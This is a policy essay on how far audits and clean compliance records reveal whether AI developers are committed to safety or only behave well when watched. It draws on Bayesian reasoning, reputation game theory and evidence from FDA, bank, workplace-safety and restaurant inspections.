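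A company is especially hard to assess when its staff are committed to safety but its board is not. The engineers run hundreds of routine tests properly, whether or not anyone is watching. Twice a year the board decides whether to release a model despite a worrying result, and it puts revenue first. How careful the company is disposed to be therefore depends on who is making the decision. An auditor who counted every decision equally would see an excellent record, because the engineers make nearly all of them, even though the board's few decisions may carry most of the danger. Governance-level audits thus have good reason to look closely at the occasions when someone overruled a safety decision.

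### If the monitoring never ends

Whether a developer behaves well by disposition or only in response to monitoring might seem not to matter as long as the monitoring continues. If inspectors are always present, a developer that behaves well only for inspectors will always behave well, and the state could rely on it without trusting it.

This objection is correct if the monitoring covers nearly everything. A hypothetical developer, Steady, complies in 95% of situations where it expects others to notice a violation and in 90% of those where it doesn't. Most of its violations are honest mistakes. A second hypothetical developer, Watchful, complies in 99% of situations where it expects detection but only 40% of the rest.

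| Share of situations in which the developer expects detection | Steady's violation rate | Watchful's violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 1% |
| 80% | 6% | about 13% |
| 50% | 7.5% | about 31% |
| 20% | 9% | about 48% |

Under complete monitoring, Watchful is the better company, and a regulator should prefer it despite Steady's good intentions. Watchful loses this advantage once coverage falls below about 93%. But if outsiders see only what the developers expect them to see, the official record will show violation rates of 5% for Steady and 1% for Watchful at every level of coverage. Watchful will therefore look better on record even when it breaks the rules five times as often as Steady.

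Nobody has measured how much the monitoring of AI developers covers, but the gaps in coverage of internal use and stolen model weights show that it is far from complete. A developer that wants to avoid scrutiny can also move risky work where inspectors don't look, so the unmonitored work may carry a disproportionate share of the risk.

Disposition also matters if oversight may be withdrawn. Legislators can repeal an audit requirement, a regulator can lose its budget, and companies can abandon a voluntary pledge such as the White House Accord. A regulator could also reduce its inspections in the hope that trust would improve the developer's conduct. This would resemble the "therapeutic trust" described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as when parents lend a teenager the car, knowing that the teenager may misuse it but hoping that the trust will encourage responsibility. The regulator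 would need a way to find out whether the attempt had failed before much harm was done.

Finally, the developer may be able to resist monitoring. Developers already have a say in who examines them and when, and a large one can also lobby for weaker laws or challenge a regulator's demands in court. A claim that monitoring will never end is therefore partly a prediction about how the developer will treat its monitors. An opportunistic developer will accept them as long as resisting would hurt it more than complying. That may change if a government comes to depend on the developer's models and can no longer credibly threaten to shut them down.

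## How much a clean record says when the developer knows it is watched

The hypothetical developer Watchful broke most rules when it expected no detection, yet its official record was slightly better than that of the well-meaning Steady. Sceptics about compliance records think the same could easily happen with real companies. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An opportunistic developer complies when outsiders are likely to detect a violation and make it costly.
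2. Developers know when outsiders are watching them.
3. Opportunistic and committed developers therefore both have clean records for the periods in which outsiders watched.
4. A clean record therefore does little to distinguish one from the other.

The argument concerns forecasts of conduct under other conditions, for instance after a regulator has cut its inspections.

### Three clean records

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a probability. In its odds form, it is a single multiplication:

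odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds here are the probability that the developer is committed divided by the probability that it is opportunistic. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the developer is committed divided by the probability of the same evidence if it is opportunistic. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

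Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be committed or opportunistic, so the odds are 1. Ten periods pass with no violation on record. A committed developer complies with probability 0.98 in each period, independently of the others, since even well-meaning companies make mistakes. The record's value as evidence depends on how it came about.

In one version, outsiders see everything and the developer knows it, so an opportunist complies with probability 0.95 in each period, compared with 0.98 for a committed developer. The chance of ten clean periods is 0.98^10, or 82%, for a committed developer and 0.95^10, or 60%, for an opportunist. The likelihood ratio is only 1.36, so ten clean periods raise the probability that the developer is committed from 50% to about 58%.

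In another version, outsiders find only one violation in ten, and an opportunist who knows this complies half the time. The chance that they record a violation in any period is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%, so the opportunist again has a 60% chance of ten clean periods. After seeing ten clean periods, the observer is about 62% confident that the developer is not an opportunist.

Finally, suppose an opportunist complies half the time because it believes nobody will ever find out, but an outsider later reconstructs everything it did from records it could not alter. An opportunist would have about one chance in a thousand of complying in all ten periods. The likelihood ratio for a clean record is therefore about 840, and the probability that the developer is committed rises above 99%.

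| How the clean record came about | Chance of it if committed | Chance of it if opportunistic | Probability of commitment afterwards | Expected compliance in the next unwatched period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer watched throughout | 82% | 60% | about 58% | about 78% |
| One violation in ten found | 98% | 60% | about 62% | about 80% |
| Developer believed itself unwatched, full check later | 82% | 0.1% | above 99% | about 98% |

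Before seeing any record, the observer expects 74% compliance in an unwatched period. Ten clean periods under full observation raise that figure by only four percentage points. The same record is a much better guide to conduct under continued observation, where the observer can expect about 97% compliance.

If a developer believes it is unwatched for one period and a later check finds that it complied, the probability that it is committed rises to 66%. That is higher than the probability after ten clean periods in either of the other two versions. Under full observation, it would take 148 clean periods to reach 99%. A developer that complied in nine of ten periods in which it believed itself unwatched would have a 94% chance of being committed, so an imperfect record can be better evidence than a clean one.

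These figures assume that an opportunist decides separately in each period whether to comply or cheat, and that the developer does not expect the later check. If an opportunist instead makes one decision and sticks to it for all ten periods, it has a 50% chance of a clean record, and the later check raises the probability of commitment only to about 62%. If the developer knows that somebody will reconstruct its conduct, it has the same reason to comply as if an auditor were present. Retrospective verification would then still deter violations, but it would reveal less about how the developer behaves when it expects no check.

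### Why opportunists imitate

The example assumed that an opportunist nearly always complies when watched. Economists have worked out when such imitation is profitable. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) studied a monopolist that faces possible rivals one after another. If a rival enters the market, the monopolist can share it and earn nothing extra, or start a price war and lose 1. If the rival stays out, the monopolist earns more than 1.

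Reinhard Selten had shown that the monopolist cannot frighten off later rivals by fighting early ones if everyone knows the monopolist's payoffs. The monopolist has no reason to fight the last rival, because nobody is left to frighten. The last rival therefore enters whatever happened before, so fighting the second-last rival achieves nothing either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier rival, back to the first.

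In Kreps and Wilson's version, the rivals think there is a small chance that the monopolist is "strong", meaning that it gains from price wars. In their worked example, the rivals initially put this chance at 10%, and a rival gains as much from peaceful entry as it loses in a price war. A weak monopolist would then fight every rival until only four were left. A strong one would do the same, so the remaining rivals would learn nothing from a fight at this stage, and their estimate would stay at 10%. Since they expect a fight, they don't enter.

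The third-last rival does enter, because a weak monopolist now fights with a probability of only one third. If the monopolist fights, the estimate rises to 25%. If the next rival also enters and the monopolist fights again, the estimate rises to 50%. A weak monopolist always gives in to the last rival.

A developer may comply for the same reason the monopolist fights price wars. Compliance costs money now but protects a reputation that will be useful later. Early compliance, however frequent, reveals nothing if an opportunist would also have complied, but a few acts of compliance near the end can reveal a lot. The end may come when a regulator's good opinion no longer matters much to the developer, perhaps because its owners are about to sell or because it expects its next model to put it far ahead of everyone else.

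*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) reached a similar result with a different kind of doubt. In its model, rivals suspect that the established firm may follow a simple rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. Without that suspicion, according to the paper, past behaviour is "utterly irrelevant in forecasting future behavior", so a record is worth consulting only if observers are unsure what kind of company they face. Milgrom and Roberts also found that a firm will pay more for a reputation when it expects to use it more often and cares more about future profits. If the same holds for developers, an opportunist that expects a long and profitable future will be especially hard to tell from a committed company.

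### Saving a betrayal for high stakes

An opportunist may also wait for a violation that is worth more. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. The other person can become credible only through actions, by repeatedly giving accurate information or performing useful services. An enemy can do this too, and each service makes the first person more willing to rely on the enemy, which increases what the enemy could gain from a betrayal. But the enemy loses that trust if a betrayal is discovered, so the enemy behaves well until the gain from one betrayal exceeds the value of being trusted in future, and then betrays the first person.

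Suppose an opportunistic developer values its regulator's trust at $20 million. Skipping tests would gain it $1 million on a routine release and $50 million on a major one, and the regulator would find out either way. The developer will test every routine release properly and cheat on the first major one. If one release in twenty is major, it has the same 95% compliance rate and the same 60% chance of ten clean periods as the watched opportunist in the first example, although it complies on none of the releases that matter most. If all ten releases on its record were routine, the record is no evidence of commitment, because this opportunist would certainly have complied each time.

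Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who studied how spies and their handlers manage a source of intelligence, summarise the research that followed Sobel as showing that early trust-building typically comes before exploitation. Axelrod (1979) described a similar choice for states that can surprise an opponent. Using the means of surprise risks revealing it, so a state has to decide whether to use it now or save it for a more important event. He warned that leaders may be overconfident in their ability to predict opponents just when the stakes become large. He also thought that better observation technology might increase the potential for deception. This could happen if more observations of harmless conduct made the observer more confident without providing evidence about the important case.

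An auditor can reduce this problem by recording how much a developer stood to gain from each violation it did not commit. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) analyses reputations for taking an action in the right circumstances, rather than for simply taking it. A developer that promises to hold back dangerous models needs this kind of reputation. Delaying every release would be pointless, and a developer whose models were all safe might keep the promise without delaying any. Outsiders can judge whether the developer keeps its promise only if they know what its tests found as well as when it released each model.

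### Noisy monitoring and the long run

The sceptical argument is weaker over very long periods, because an opportunist may be unable to keep up its imitation. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied a long-lived player whose actions others can judge only from signals, such as product quality, that depend partly on chance. The player is either a "commitment" type that always takes the same action or a "normal" type that maximises its payoff.

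If others could see every action, a single lapse would expose a normal player, so it would never lapse and could keep its reputation forever. When signals are noisy, a lapse does much less damage. Suppose audits of a careful developer produce a bad report 10% of the time, and audits of a careless one 30% of the time. An observer who is 99% sure that the developer is careful will still be 97% sure after a bad report, while one who is 50% sure will drop to 25%. A developer with an excellent reputation can therefore be careless once and lose very little of it.

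An opportunist can't always be careful either. If observers expected even opportunists to be careful in every period, they would blame bad reports on chance, and an opportunist would have no reason to be careful. So in equilibrium it must sometimes cut corners. Each lapse has a tiny effect, but the signals accumulate over time, and the observers almost surely learn which type they are facing.

In the example, even a developer that was careless every year would go through about 30 yearly audits, on average, before the observer's confidence fell from 99% to 50%. One that cut corners only occasionally would take longer to expose. The result also assumes that the player's type never changes. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a realistic model of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing the uncertainty, such as a type that can change. A new chief executive or owner could renew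 the uncertainty about an AI company, and observers would then have to discount their evidence about the old management.

### What incentives hide

Rewards and penalties make motives harder to infer even when nobody is deliberately imitating anyone. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, Bénabou and Tirole (2006) assume that people may do good because they care about the cause, want the reward or want to look good. An observer can infer only the sum of these motives from the action. An unusually generous act is good evidence that the person cares about the cause if there is no reward, but if there is one, the person may just care more than others about money.

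In their simplest case, the share of unusually good conduct that an observer should attribute to real concern for the cause is

1 / (1 + *y*²*θ*²)

where *y* is the size of the reward and *θ* measures how widely people differ in their desire for money compared with how widely they differ in their concern for the cause. With no reward, the share is 1. When *yθ* is 1 it falls to a half, and when *yθ* is 2 it falls to a fifth. A fine for bad conduct has the same effect as a reward for good conduct. The formula assumes that the two motives vary independently and that everyone cares equally about their image.

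Publicity generally encourages good behaviour, but it has a similar drawback. Because some people care more about their image than others, observers begin to suspect that a public good deed was done for show. Bénabou and Tirole note that anonymous gifts typically make up less than 1% of donations and that people widely consider them the most admirable.

Bénabou and Tirole compare their theory with an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, who asked 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52% of the women and 28% of the men agreed. When the researchers offered about $7, the women's rate fell to 30%, while the men's rose to 37%, a change too small to be statistically significant. When participants could pass the money on to a cancer charity, the women's rate returned to 53%. The theory fits these results if women care more than men about appearing compassionate,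 which Bénabou and Tirole assume and the experiment did not test.

Companies differ from blood donors, and the size of the incentive matters. If a developer spends far more on testing than New York could fine it, the threat of a fine explains its conduct poorly, though fear of losing contracts and customers might explain it.

### Where the sceptical argument is weak

An opportunist that is watched will find compliance worthwhile only if it costs less than a clean record brings in. The sceptic assumes that this is always so. Suppose a clean record brings a developer $25 million a year in extra business. A committed developer already has the staff and tools for careful testing, so a clean record costs it only $10 million a year. An opportunist would have to build these from scratch, at $40 million a year. Only the committed developer will comply, so a clean record will identify it. Economists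 call this outcome "separating". If a government then makes a clean record a condition of contracts worth $60 million a year, the opportunist will comply too, and records will no longer distinguish the two types. Economists call this "pooling".

If regulators and customers offer a larger reward for clean records, more developers may comply, but each clean record becomes weaker evidence of commitment. A clean record may also reflect wealth rather than commitment, because a rich opportunist may afford compliance more easily than a poor but committed start-up.

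An opportunist under observation can imitate goodwill more easily than skill. If skilled developers pass each demanding audit with probability 0.98 and unskilled ones with probability 0.7, ten clean audits raise the probability that a developer is skilled from 50% to 97%. An observer could still be almost as unsure of the developer's commitment as before. Skill is also useful when no one is watching, if the developer chooses to use it. Audits that require a developer to demonstrate difficult work are therefore better evidence of its future performance than audits that check whether documents exist.

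Developers also probably do not always know when they are watched. A company knows the date of its yearly audit, but it may not know whether an employee will talk to a journalist or a customer will discover a fault. An opportunist that is unsure will comply more often, and one that guesses wrong may reveal itself. Suppose a developer correctly believes it is watched in eight periods and wrongly believes it is unwatched in the other two. If outsiders later find that it complied in all ten, the probability that it is committed rises to 83%, compared with 58% if it had known it was watched throughout. Researchers have looked for such cases in other industries, where firms sometimes misjudge or cannot predict when somebody is measuring their conduct.

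A violation can be informative even when a clean record isn't. In the original example, one violation lowers the probability of commitment from 50% to 29% if it happened under full observation, and to 4% if it happened when the developer thought it was unwatched.

Finally, years of supervision may change the developer, since the habits and procedures it adopts for its auditors can outlast the audits. If 5% of the remaining opportunists became reliably careful each year, 40% of the original group would have done so after ten years. An observer who initially expected 50% of developers to be careful could then expect 70% of those supervised for ten years to be careful, even if audit results did not distinguish careful developers from opportunists. In that case, time under supervision would be a better predictor than a clean record. However, the 5% is invented, and supervision could instead make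 developers less careful.

### Whether control reduces voluntary effort

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested that possibility in a laboratory game. One participant, the principal, benefited from the work of another, the agent. Before the agent chose how much to do, the principal could set a minimum or leave the choice free. A minimum rules out only the least helpful choices, so one might expect it to do no harm.

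Most agents did less when the principal imposed the minimum. Asked how they felt about it, most of those who reacted badly said they took it as a sign of distrust. Principals' earnings did not rise or fall steadily with the amount of control. A higher minimum forces more out of unwilling agents, and at some point this may outweigh what willing agents hold back.

A later attempt to repeat the experiment weakened this finding, because the hidden costs it found were mostly small. The researchers' questionnaire about imagined workplaces still produced answers much like the original ones, so people may overstate how much control would demotivate them. However, when the researchers paid everyone a flat fee regardless of what they did in the game, the hidden costs outweighed the benefits of control.

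Companies may react less emotionally than people in laboratory experiments, but their employees do much of the work that a safety framework cannot specify. An engineer who used to spend evenings looking for unexpected dangers may stop after management replaces her judgement with a checklist designed for the auditor. If the auditor checks only the list, the developer's record will stay clean even though its testing has become less thorough. The developer might also test less after the audits end than it did before they began.

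Any loss of enthusiasm has to be weighed against the violations that audits prevent, so these findings do not justify leaving developers unsupervised. As a precaution, an auditor can record what a developer does beyond its minimum obligations and check whether this declines under supervision.

### Should rising scrutiny raise the bar?

Some critics of AI companies argue that observers should demand stronger evidence of good faith as scrutiny increases. They reason that a closely watched company will avoid acts that could bring sanctions, such as falsifying data. It will prefer tactics it can defend if caught, such as leaving things out of reports, narrowing what an evaluator may examine or choosing a convenient time to publish. On this view, respectable-looking conduct becomes weaker evidence of good faith while more powerful models make misjudging a company's intentions more harmful.

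These critics would give a company credit mainly for actions that are hard to explain without good faith, such as letting outside evaluators publish without its approval, disclosing an incident before anyone else discovers it, or supporting binding legislation that it had opposed for commercial reasons. They would give almost no credit for essays, voluntary reports and general expressions of concern.

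The arithmetic supports part of this argument. If scrutiny raises an opportunistic developer's compliance rate from 50% to 95%, the likelihood ratio for each compliant period falls from 1.96 to 1.03. Someone who still used the higher ratio would soon trust the developer too much.

But a likelihood ratio close to 1 gives observers no new reason for distrust, so anyone who thinks a developer is acting in bad faith needs other evidence. Giving developers no credit for a clean record could also make their conduct worse, because in the reputation models an opportunist behaves well only as long as this improves how others treat it. The critics accept that pressure directed mainly at the most open companies could discourage openness.

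The best reply to the critics is that scrutiny makes a clean record more reliable as an account of what the developer did. In the original example, developers with ten clean periods have committed about two undetected violations on average when outsiders find one violation in ten, and none under full observation. A customer who wants to know whether a developer followed its rules last year should therefore trust a clean record more as scrutiny increases. But a regulator deciding whether to cut inspections should take the critics' advice, because the cut would remove an opportunist's reason for complying.

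The reply applies only to the systems that are scrutinized. If a developer can decide which systems an evaluator may examine, examining those systems more thoroughly will not reveal what the developer did with the others.

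## Whether inspections and audits predict later failures

A regulator may not care about companies' motives if inspection results predict which companies will fail. Researchers have tested this in several industries by comparing inspectors' findings with what later went wrong. The findings often predict failures, but they can lose much of their predictive value within months, and they depend on who carried out the inspection.

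### Medical devices and returning investigators

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories that make medical devices. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017), Ball, Siemsen and Shah used seven years of data to test whether plants with worse inspection results later had more recalls of defective devices. The data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants, according to INFORMS, the journal's publisher, in *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017).

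The researchers estimated each plant's recall hazard, the rate at which recalls occur at a given time, and allowed for plants with several recalls. Inspection outcomes reliably predicted later recalls, but they became an unreliable predictor as the same investigator returned to the same plant. Ball says in the press release that the outcomes were highly predictive only when the investigator had never inspected the plant before.

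Recalls also became more likely with repeat visits by the same investigator. Compared with an investigator's first visit to a plant, the recall hazard was 21% higher at the second visit and 57% higher at the third, regardless of what the inspection found. If 5% of plants had a recall in the year after a first visit, about 6% would have one after a second visit and nearly 8% after a third. A regulator that kept sending the same investigator would therefore be relying on less reliable inspections at plants where recalls were more likely.

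Siemsen suggests that plant managers and investigators get to know each other, which lets the plant relax its standards. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result. The researchers found the rising hazard in a post hoc analysis, and they used existing records rather than assigning investigators at random, so other differences between first and third visits might explain part of the increase. If familiarity is the cause, rotating investigators would be a cheap remedy. INFORMS reports an estimate that rotation would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, and cost the FDA an extra $800,000 in travel.

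### How long a bank rating stays useful

Bank ratings can be used to test how quickly findings go out of date, because supervisors rate every bank and many banks have failed. US examiners visit a bank, study its confidential files and grade its capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity, whose initials spell CAMEL, the name of the rating. It became CAMELS when regulators added sensitivity to market risk. Examiners grade each component, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

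Cole and Gunther (1998), in *Predicting Bank Failures*, compared these ratings with forecasts that anyone could have made from public accounts. Their companion paper, *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life* (1995), describes the test. They estimated how each of seven measures from banks' accounts at the end of 1985, such as equity, overdue loans and income, was related to failure over roughly the next two years. They then applied the resulting formula to the accounts for the end of 1987 to forecast which banks would fail between April 1988 and March 1990.

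Of the 9,880 banks with available ratings, 244 failed in that period. Cole and Gunther ranked the banks from worst to best, once by examiners' ratings and once by the formula, and counted the failures in the worst tenth of each ranking. Picking a tenth of the banks at random would have caught 10% of the failures on average.

| Date of the accounts behind the rating | Banks | Failures caught by examiners' ratings | Failures caught by public accounts |
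|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Third or fourth quarter of 1987 | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Second to fourth quarter of 1987 | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Any quarter of 1987 | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| Any date | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| 1986 or earlier only | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

Recent ratings did about as well as the formula, but the formula was clearly better once the sample included ratings three quarters old. Ratings from 1986 or earlier still caught far more failures than random picks would have, but they missed 41% of them, while the accounts missed only 5%. Nearly all the failures at those banks could therefore have been foreseen with up-to-date information.

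The formula partly used the examiners' own discoveries, so it would be wrong to conclude that regulators could have stopped visiting banks. When examiners find a loan that the borrower will not repay, they make the bank record the loss, which then appears in its next public accounts. Cole and Gunther recommend using accounts to supplement examinations. They also note that examiners never meant the rating to measure the probability of failure, and that supervisors try to rescue the banks they rate badly.

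Hirtle and Lopez (1999), in *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations*, reached a more favourable estimate by asking a different question. They used about 49,000 examinations from 1989 to 1995 to see how long an old rating added information about a bank's current condition beyond what was in the public accounts. The confidential part of the old examination stopped being useful after six to twelve quarters, and sooner at troubled banks and in years when the whole industry was in difficulty.

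The two results are compatible, because a nine-month-old rating can be a worse guide than fresh accounts and still contain information the accounts lack. But Hirtle and Lopez measured a bank's current condition by its next examination rating, so part of the agreement they found may come from examiners using the same methods and missing the same problems. Cole and Gunther used bank failure, a more independent outcome.

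If findings about AI developers go out of date as quickly as the bank ratings did, a yearly audit in Illinois would be a poor guide to a developer's conduct for part of each year. Banks also file accounts every quarter in a standard format, which is why the formula could make up for old ratings. AI developers file nothing comparable. The closest are the confidential summaries of internal-use risk that they send to California, which no independent auditor has to check. No one could yet estimate a formula like Cole and Gunther's for AI developers, because doing so typically takes 50 to 100 failures.

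### Later evidence from banks

*Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses data on most US commercial banks from 1863 to 2024. Failing banks typically had rising losses, falling solvency and a growing dependence on expensive funding, so failures were highly predictable from simple measures in published accounts.

*Supervising Failing Banks* (2025), by the same economists, finds that supervisors anticipate most bank failures with high accuracy. This is weaker support for inspection records than it seems, because supervisors also help to decide which banks fail. A supervisor who rates a bank badly and then closes it will appear to have predicted the failure accurately. Most failures occur when a supervisor closes a bank because the equity recorded in its accounts is too low, and supervisors reduce that equity when they make a troubled bank admit its losses. Correia and colleagues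 used differences in strictness during the global financial crisis to show that stricter supervision made closure more likely and faster.

Recalls may have a milder form of this problem, since an FDA investigator who finds a defect could prompt the company to recall the device. AI regulators would create the same problem if they counted only their own penalties as failures.

Bank examiners learn things that banks' accounts don't show. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Supervision as Information Production*, studied confidential ratings of 2,593 US bank holding companies from 2005 to 2023. Observable financial and market data together explained 70% to 80% of the variation in the ratings. The remaining variation was informative, because banks rated more leniently than the data implied later had more bad loans. Banks rated more harshly took less risk and held more capital, though they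 grew more slowly. Beyhaghi and colleagues also found that supervisors tended to be lenient before crises and strict after them, so the ratings were too generous when an accurate warning would have been most useful.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023. Its customers had asked to withdraw $42 billion the day before and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) lists the ratings that federal and California examiners had given the bank.

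| Examination began | Examiners issued their report | Overall rating | Management | Liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | March 2019 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| November 2019 | April 2020 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| November 2020 | May 2021 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| September 2021 | August 2022 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

For more than three years the bank had a satisfactory overall rating and the best possible grade for liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals. Its assets grew from about $50 billion to more than $200 billion in that time. The last rating took eleven months to complete, and the bank failed seven months later. Examiners never lowered its grade for sensitivity to market risk, although rising interest rates caused the losses that alarmed its customers. In January 2023 officials discussed a plan to lower that grade, according to notes quoted in the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*.

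The examiners had seen much of the risk. In their March 2019 report, they noted that the bank depended on deposits from investment firms that moved large sums irregularly, and they told the bank to manage this risk better. They still gave it a 1 for liquidity because it had ample funds at the time. By the end of 2022, the bank's parent company had 31 open supervisory findings, according to the Federal Reserve's review. Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* reports that other banks the Federal Reserve supervised had around ten.

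Anyone who could read the findings therefore had more warning than someone who saw only the grade. One bank cannot prove that the number of open findings predicts failure, since a large bank examined often will accumulate more of them. But the case is a reason to be careful with one-word audit results for AI developers, because an auditor who must choose between "compliant" and "non-compliant" may record a serious concern and still choose "compliant".

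The bank's good standing also reduced the attention it received. When supervisors prioritized banks for scrutiny at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, they judged Silicon Valley Bank to be low risk and cancelled five planned examinations of particular activities. Its assets more than doubled between early 2018 and the end of 2020, which made its ratings less informative while supervisors were relying on them to reduce scrutiny.

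US banking regulators have since proposed tying the ratings more closely to a bank's financial condition and reducing the influence of the management grade on the overall rating, according to Debevoise's *What the FFIEC’s Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026). At Silicon Valley Bank, management was the only component that examiners lowered to 3 in August 2022, so the overall rating might have stayed at 2 if management had carried less weight. A finding about management can precede financial trouble, but it requires more judgement from the examiner than a measure of capital does. Auditors who assess how an AI company makes safety decisions will have to make similar judgements.

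### Bad records and clean ones

In Cole and Gunther's figures for 9,880 banks, a bad rating changed the odds of failure more than a good one did. The worst-rated tenth contained about 181 of the 244 failures, so roughly 18% of the banks in that tenth failed, compared with 0.7% of the rest. Relative to the odds for all the banks, being in the worst tenth multiplied the odds of failure by about nine, while a better rating divided them by about three and a half.

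A good rating was much weaker evidence that a bank would survive if the rating was old. Among banks with ratings from the last quarter of 1987, those outside the worst tenth had odds of failure about an eighth of the group's average. Among banks last rated on accounts from 1986 or earlier, those outside the worst tenth had odds a little under half of their group's average. The two groups may have differed in other ways, since regulators chose when to visit each bank. Even so, a two-year-old clean audit may give a customer only a small part of the reassurance that a recent one would.

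*The Contribution of On-site Examination Ratings to an Empirical Model of Bank Failures* found that a downgrade raised the probability of failure more when the bank's rating was already weak. A fall from 3 to 4, for example, raised it more than a fall from 1 to 2. A regulator that sorts companies only into "clean" and "not clean" loses this information.

A bad record may predict further trouble, but not what kind. *Safety regulation enforcement and production safety* (Fan, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) studied 2,965 listed US manufacturers and 4,474 violation records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency. Companies with past violations later broke the same clause of the rules less often, but they broke other clauses more often and had more violations in total.

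If an inspector cites a factory for having no written procedure for storing dangerous chemicals, the factory may write one but never train its staff to follow it. An inspector who returns to check the procedure will record an improvement, even though the lack of training may still cause an accident. An AI developer could likewise fix the test that an auditor criticised and leave the rest of its testing unchanged.

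Closer scrutiny may again explain part of this. Employees' complaints are the most common reason for the agency's inspections, and workers at a company with a known violation might be quicker to complain. Fan and colleagues found that companies behaved better after violations when the fines had been larger or when they held a certificate for a voluntary safety management system. Companies that seek a certificate may already have been more willing to improve, so the certificate itself may not have caused the better conduct.

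### How the inspector shapes the record

Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, analysed 426,831 unannounced state inspections of 60,976 Florida restaurants by 358 inspectors. Inspectors reported an average of 9.36 violations on their first visit to a restaurant, almost two more than on return visits. The number dropped sharply on an inspector's second visit, changed little on later visits and rose again when a new inspector took over.

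The pattern remained after Jin and Lee adjusted for how the state assigned inspectors, so it is unlikely to have arisen because the state sent new inspectors to the dirtiest restaurants. Bribery is also an unlikely explanation, because a restaurant had little to gain from corrupting an inspector. Only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine, the average fine was $861, and a separate office set the amount.

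Jin and Lee favour two other explanations. One is that restaurants learn what their inspector cares about and concentrate on that, leaving faults that the next inspector will notice. The other is that inspectors pay most attention on their first visit, when they don't yet know where to look, and later return mainly to the places where they found problems before. After Jin and Lee allowed for differences between inspectors' standards, a new inspector still reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit, probably because the new inspector paid more attention.

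A restaurant that never changed could have nine violations one year and seven the next if the same inspector returned, and so appear to improve. An AI developer that kept the same auditor for several years could also have fewer findings without improving, because it would know which documents the auditor asks for and which staff the auditor likes to interview. A fall in findings is better evidence of improvement if a different auditor did the later audits.

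The choice of inspector mattered even more than the number of visits. A typical restaurant inspection found only about eight violations, but after Jin and Lee adjusted for the restaurant and the date, most inspectors' averages ranged from six violations below the norm to sixteen above it. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that some bank examiners were also consistently stricter than others. Two AI developers that behave identically could therefore end up with quite different records, particularly under the White House Accord, which lets each company choose its own auditor.

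Inspection results can depend on factors unrelated to the company, such as the inspector's schedule and previous visit. In *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) studied thousands of food safety inspections and found that inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations with each successive inspection in a day. By the fifth inspection, the shortfall would be about 12%. Inspectors also cited 5.07% fewer violations when a visit was likely to make them finish work late, and 1.51% more for each additional violation they had found at the previous place. None of these effects is large, but each makes the record less reliable.

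Payment can also influence auditors, because one who depends on a company for next year's fee has a reason to overlook problems this year. Ibanez and Toffel cite several studies, including a 2013 experiment by Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat, as evidence that an inspection firm's scrutiny depends on whether the inspected company hires and pays it. They also list competition between inspection firms and the chance to sell the client other services as influences. All three could affect audits of AI developers, who would be valuable customers for any large consulting firm.

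Rotating inspectors would address some of these problems. Jin and Lee point out that better training could make inspectors more consistent but wouldn't stop their attention from declining, whereas regularly replacing them would help with both. Ball and colleagues propose never sending the same investigator to a plant twice, or at least not twice in a row.

However, a newcomer knows less about the company, and research on banks suggests that access can be valuable. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that examiners' ratings stayed closer to what public data would predict when the examiners had less access to private information, for instance because they worked off-site or more than 50 miles from the bank. Examiners who worked on-site and nearby were better placed to learn things that outsiders could not. An evaluator embedded in an AI company for a period would have unusually good access but would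 also get to know the staff very well. Existing studies do not show when the drawbacks of that familiarity start to outweigh the benefits of access.

### Certified sites that failed

Critics of auditing often point to disasters at places that had recently passed an inspection. In 2012 a fire killed more than 250 people at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, weeks after the factory received a certificate for its working conditions. In 2019 a mining dam near Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed and killed about 270 people, a few months after auditors declared it stable.

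Such cases show that a certificate can be badly wrong, and investigators can learn from them how auditors missed a danger. They cannot provide an error rate, because people hear about the certified sites that collapse but not the many that stand. Calculating how often certified sites fail requires knowing how many sites were certified. Testing whether certification predicts failure also requires the failure rate at sites that auditors rejected or never visited.

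Suppose a country has 10,000 certified factories, of which 0.1% have a fatal fire each year, and 100 uncertified ones, of which 5% do. An uncertified factory is then 50 times as likely to have a fatal fire, but ten of the fifteen fires occur at certified factories, so a newspaper could truthfully report that two thirds of the burned factories had passed their audits. If the same five fires had occurred among 5,000 uncertified factories instead of 100, both groups would have the same fire rate, and certification would not predict fires.

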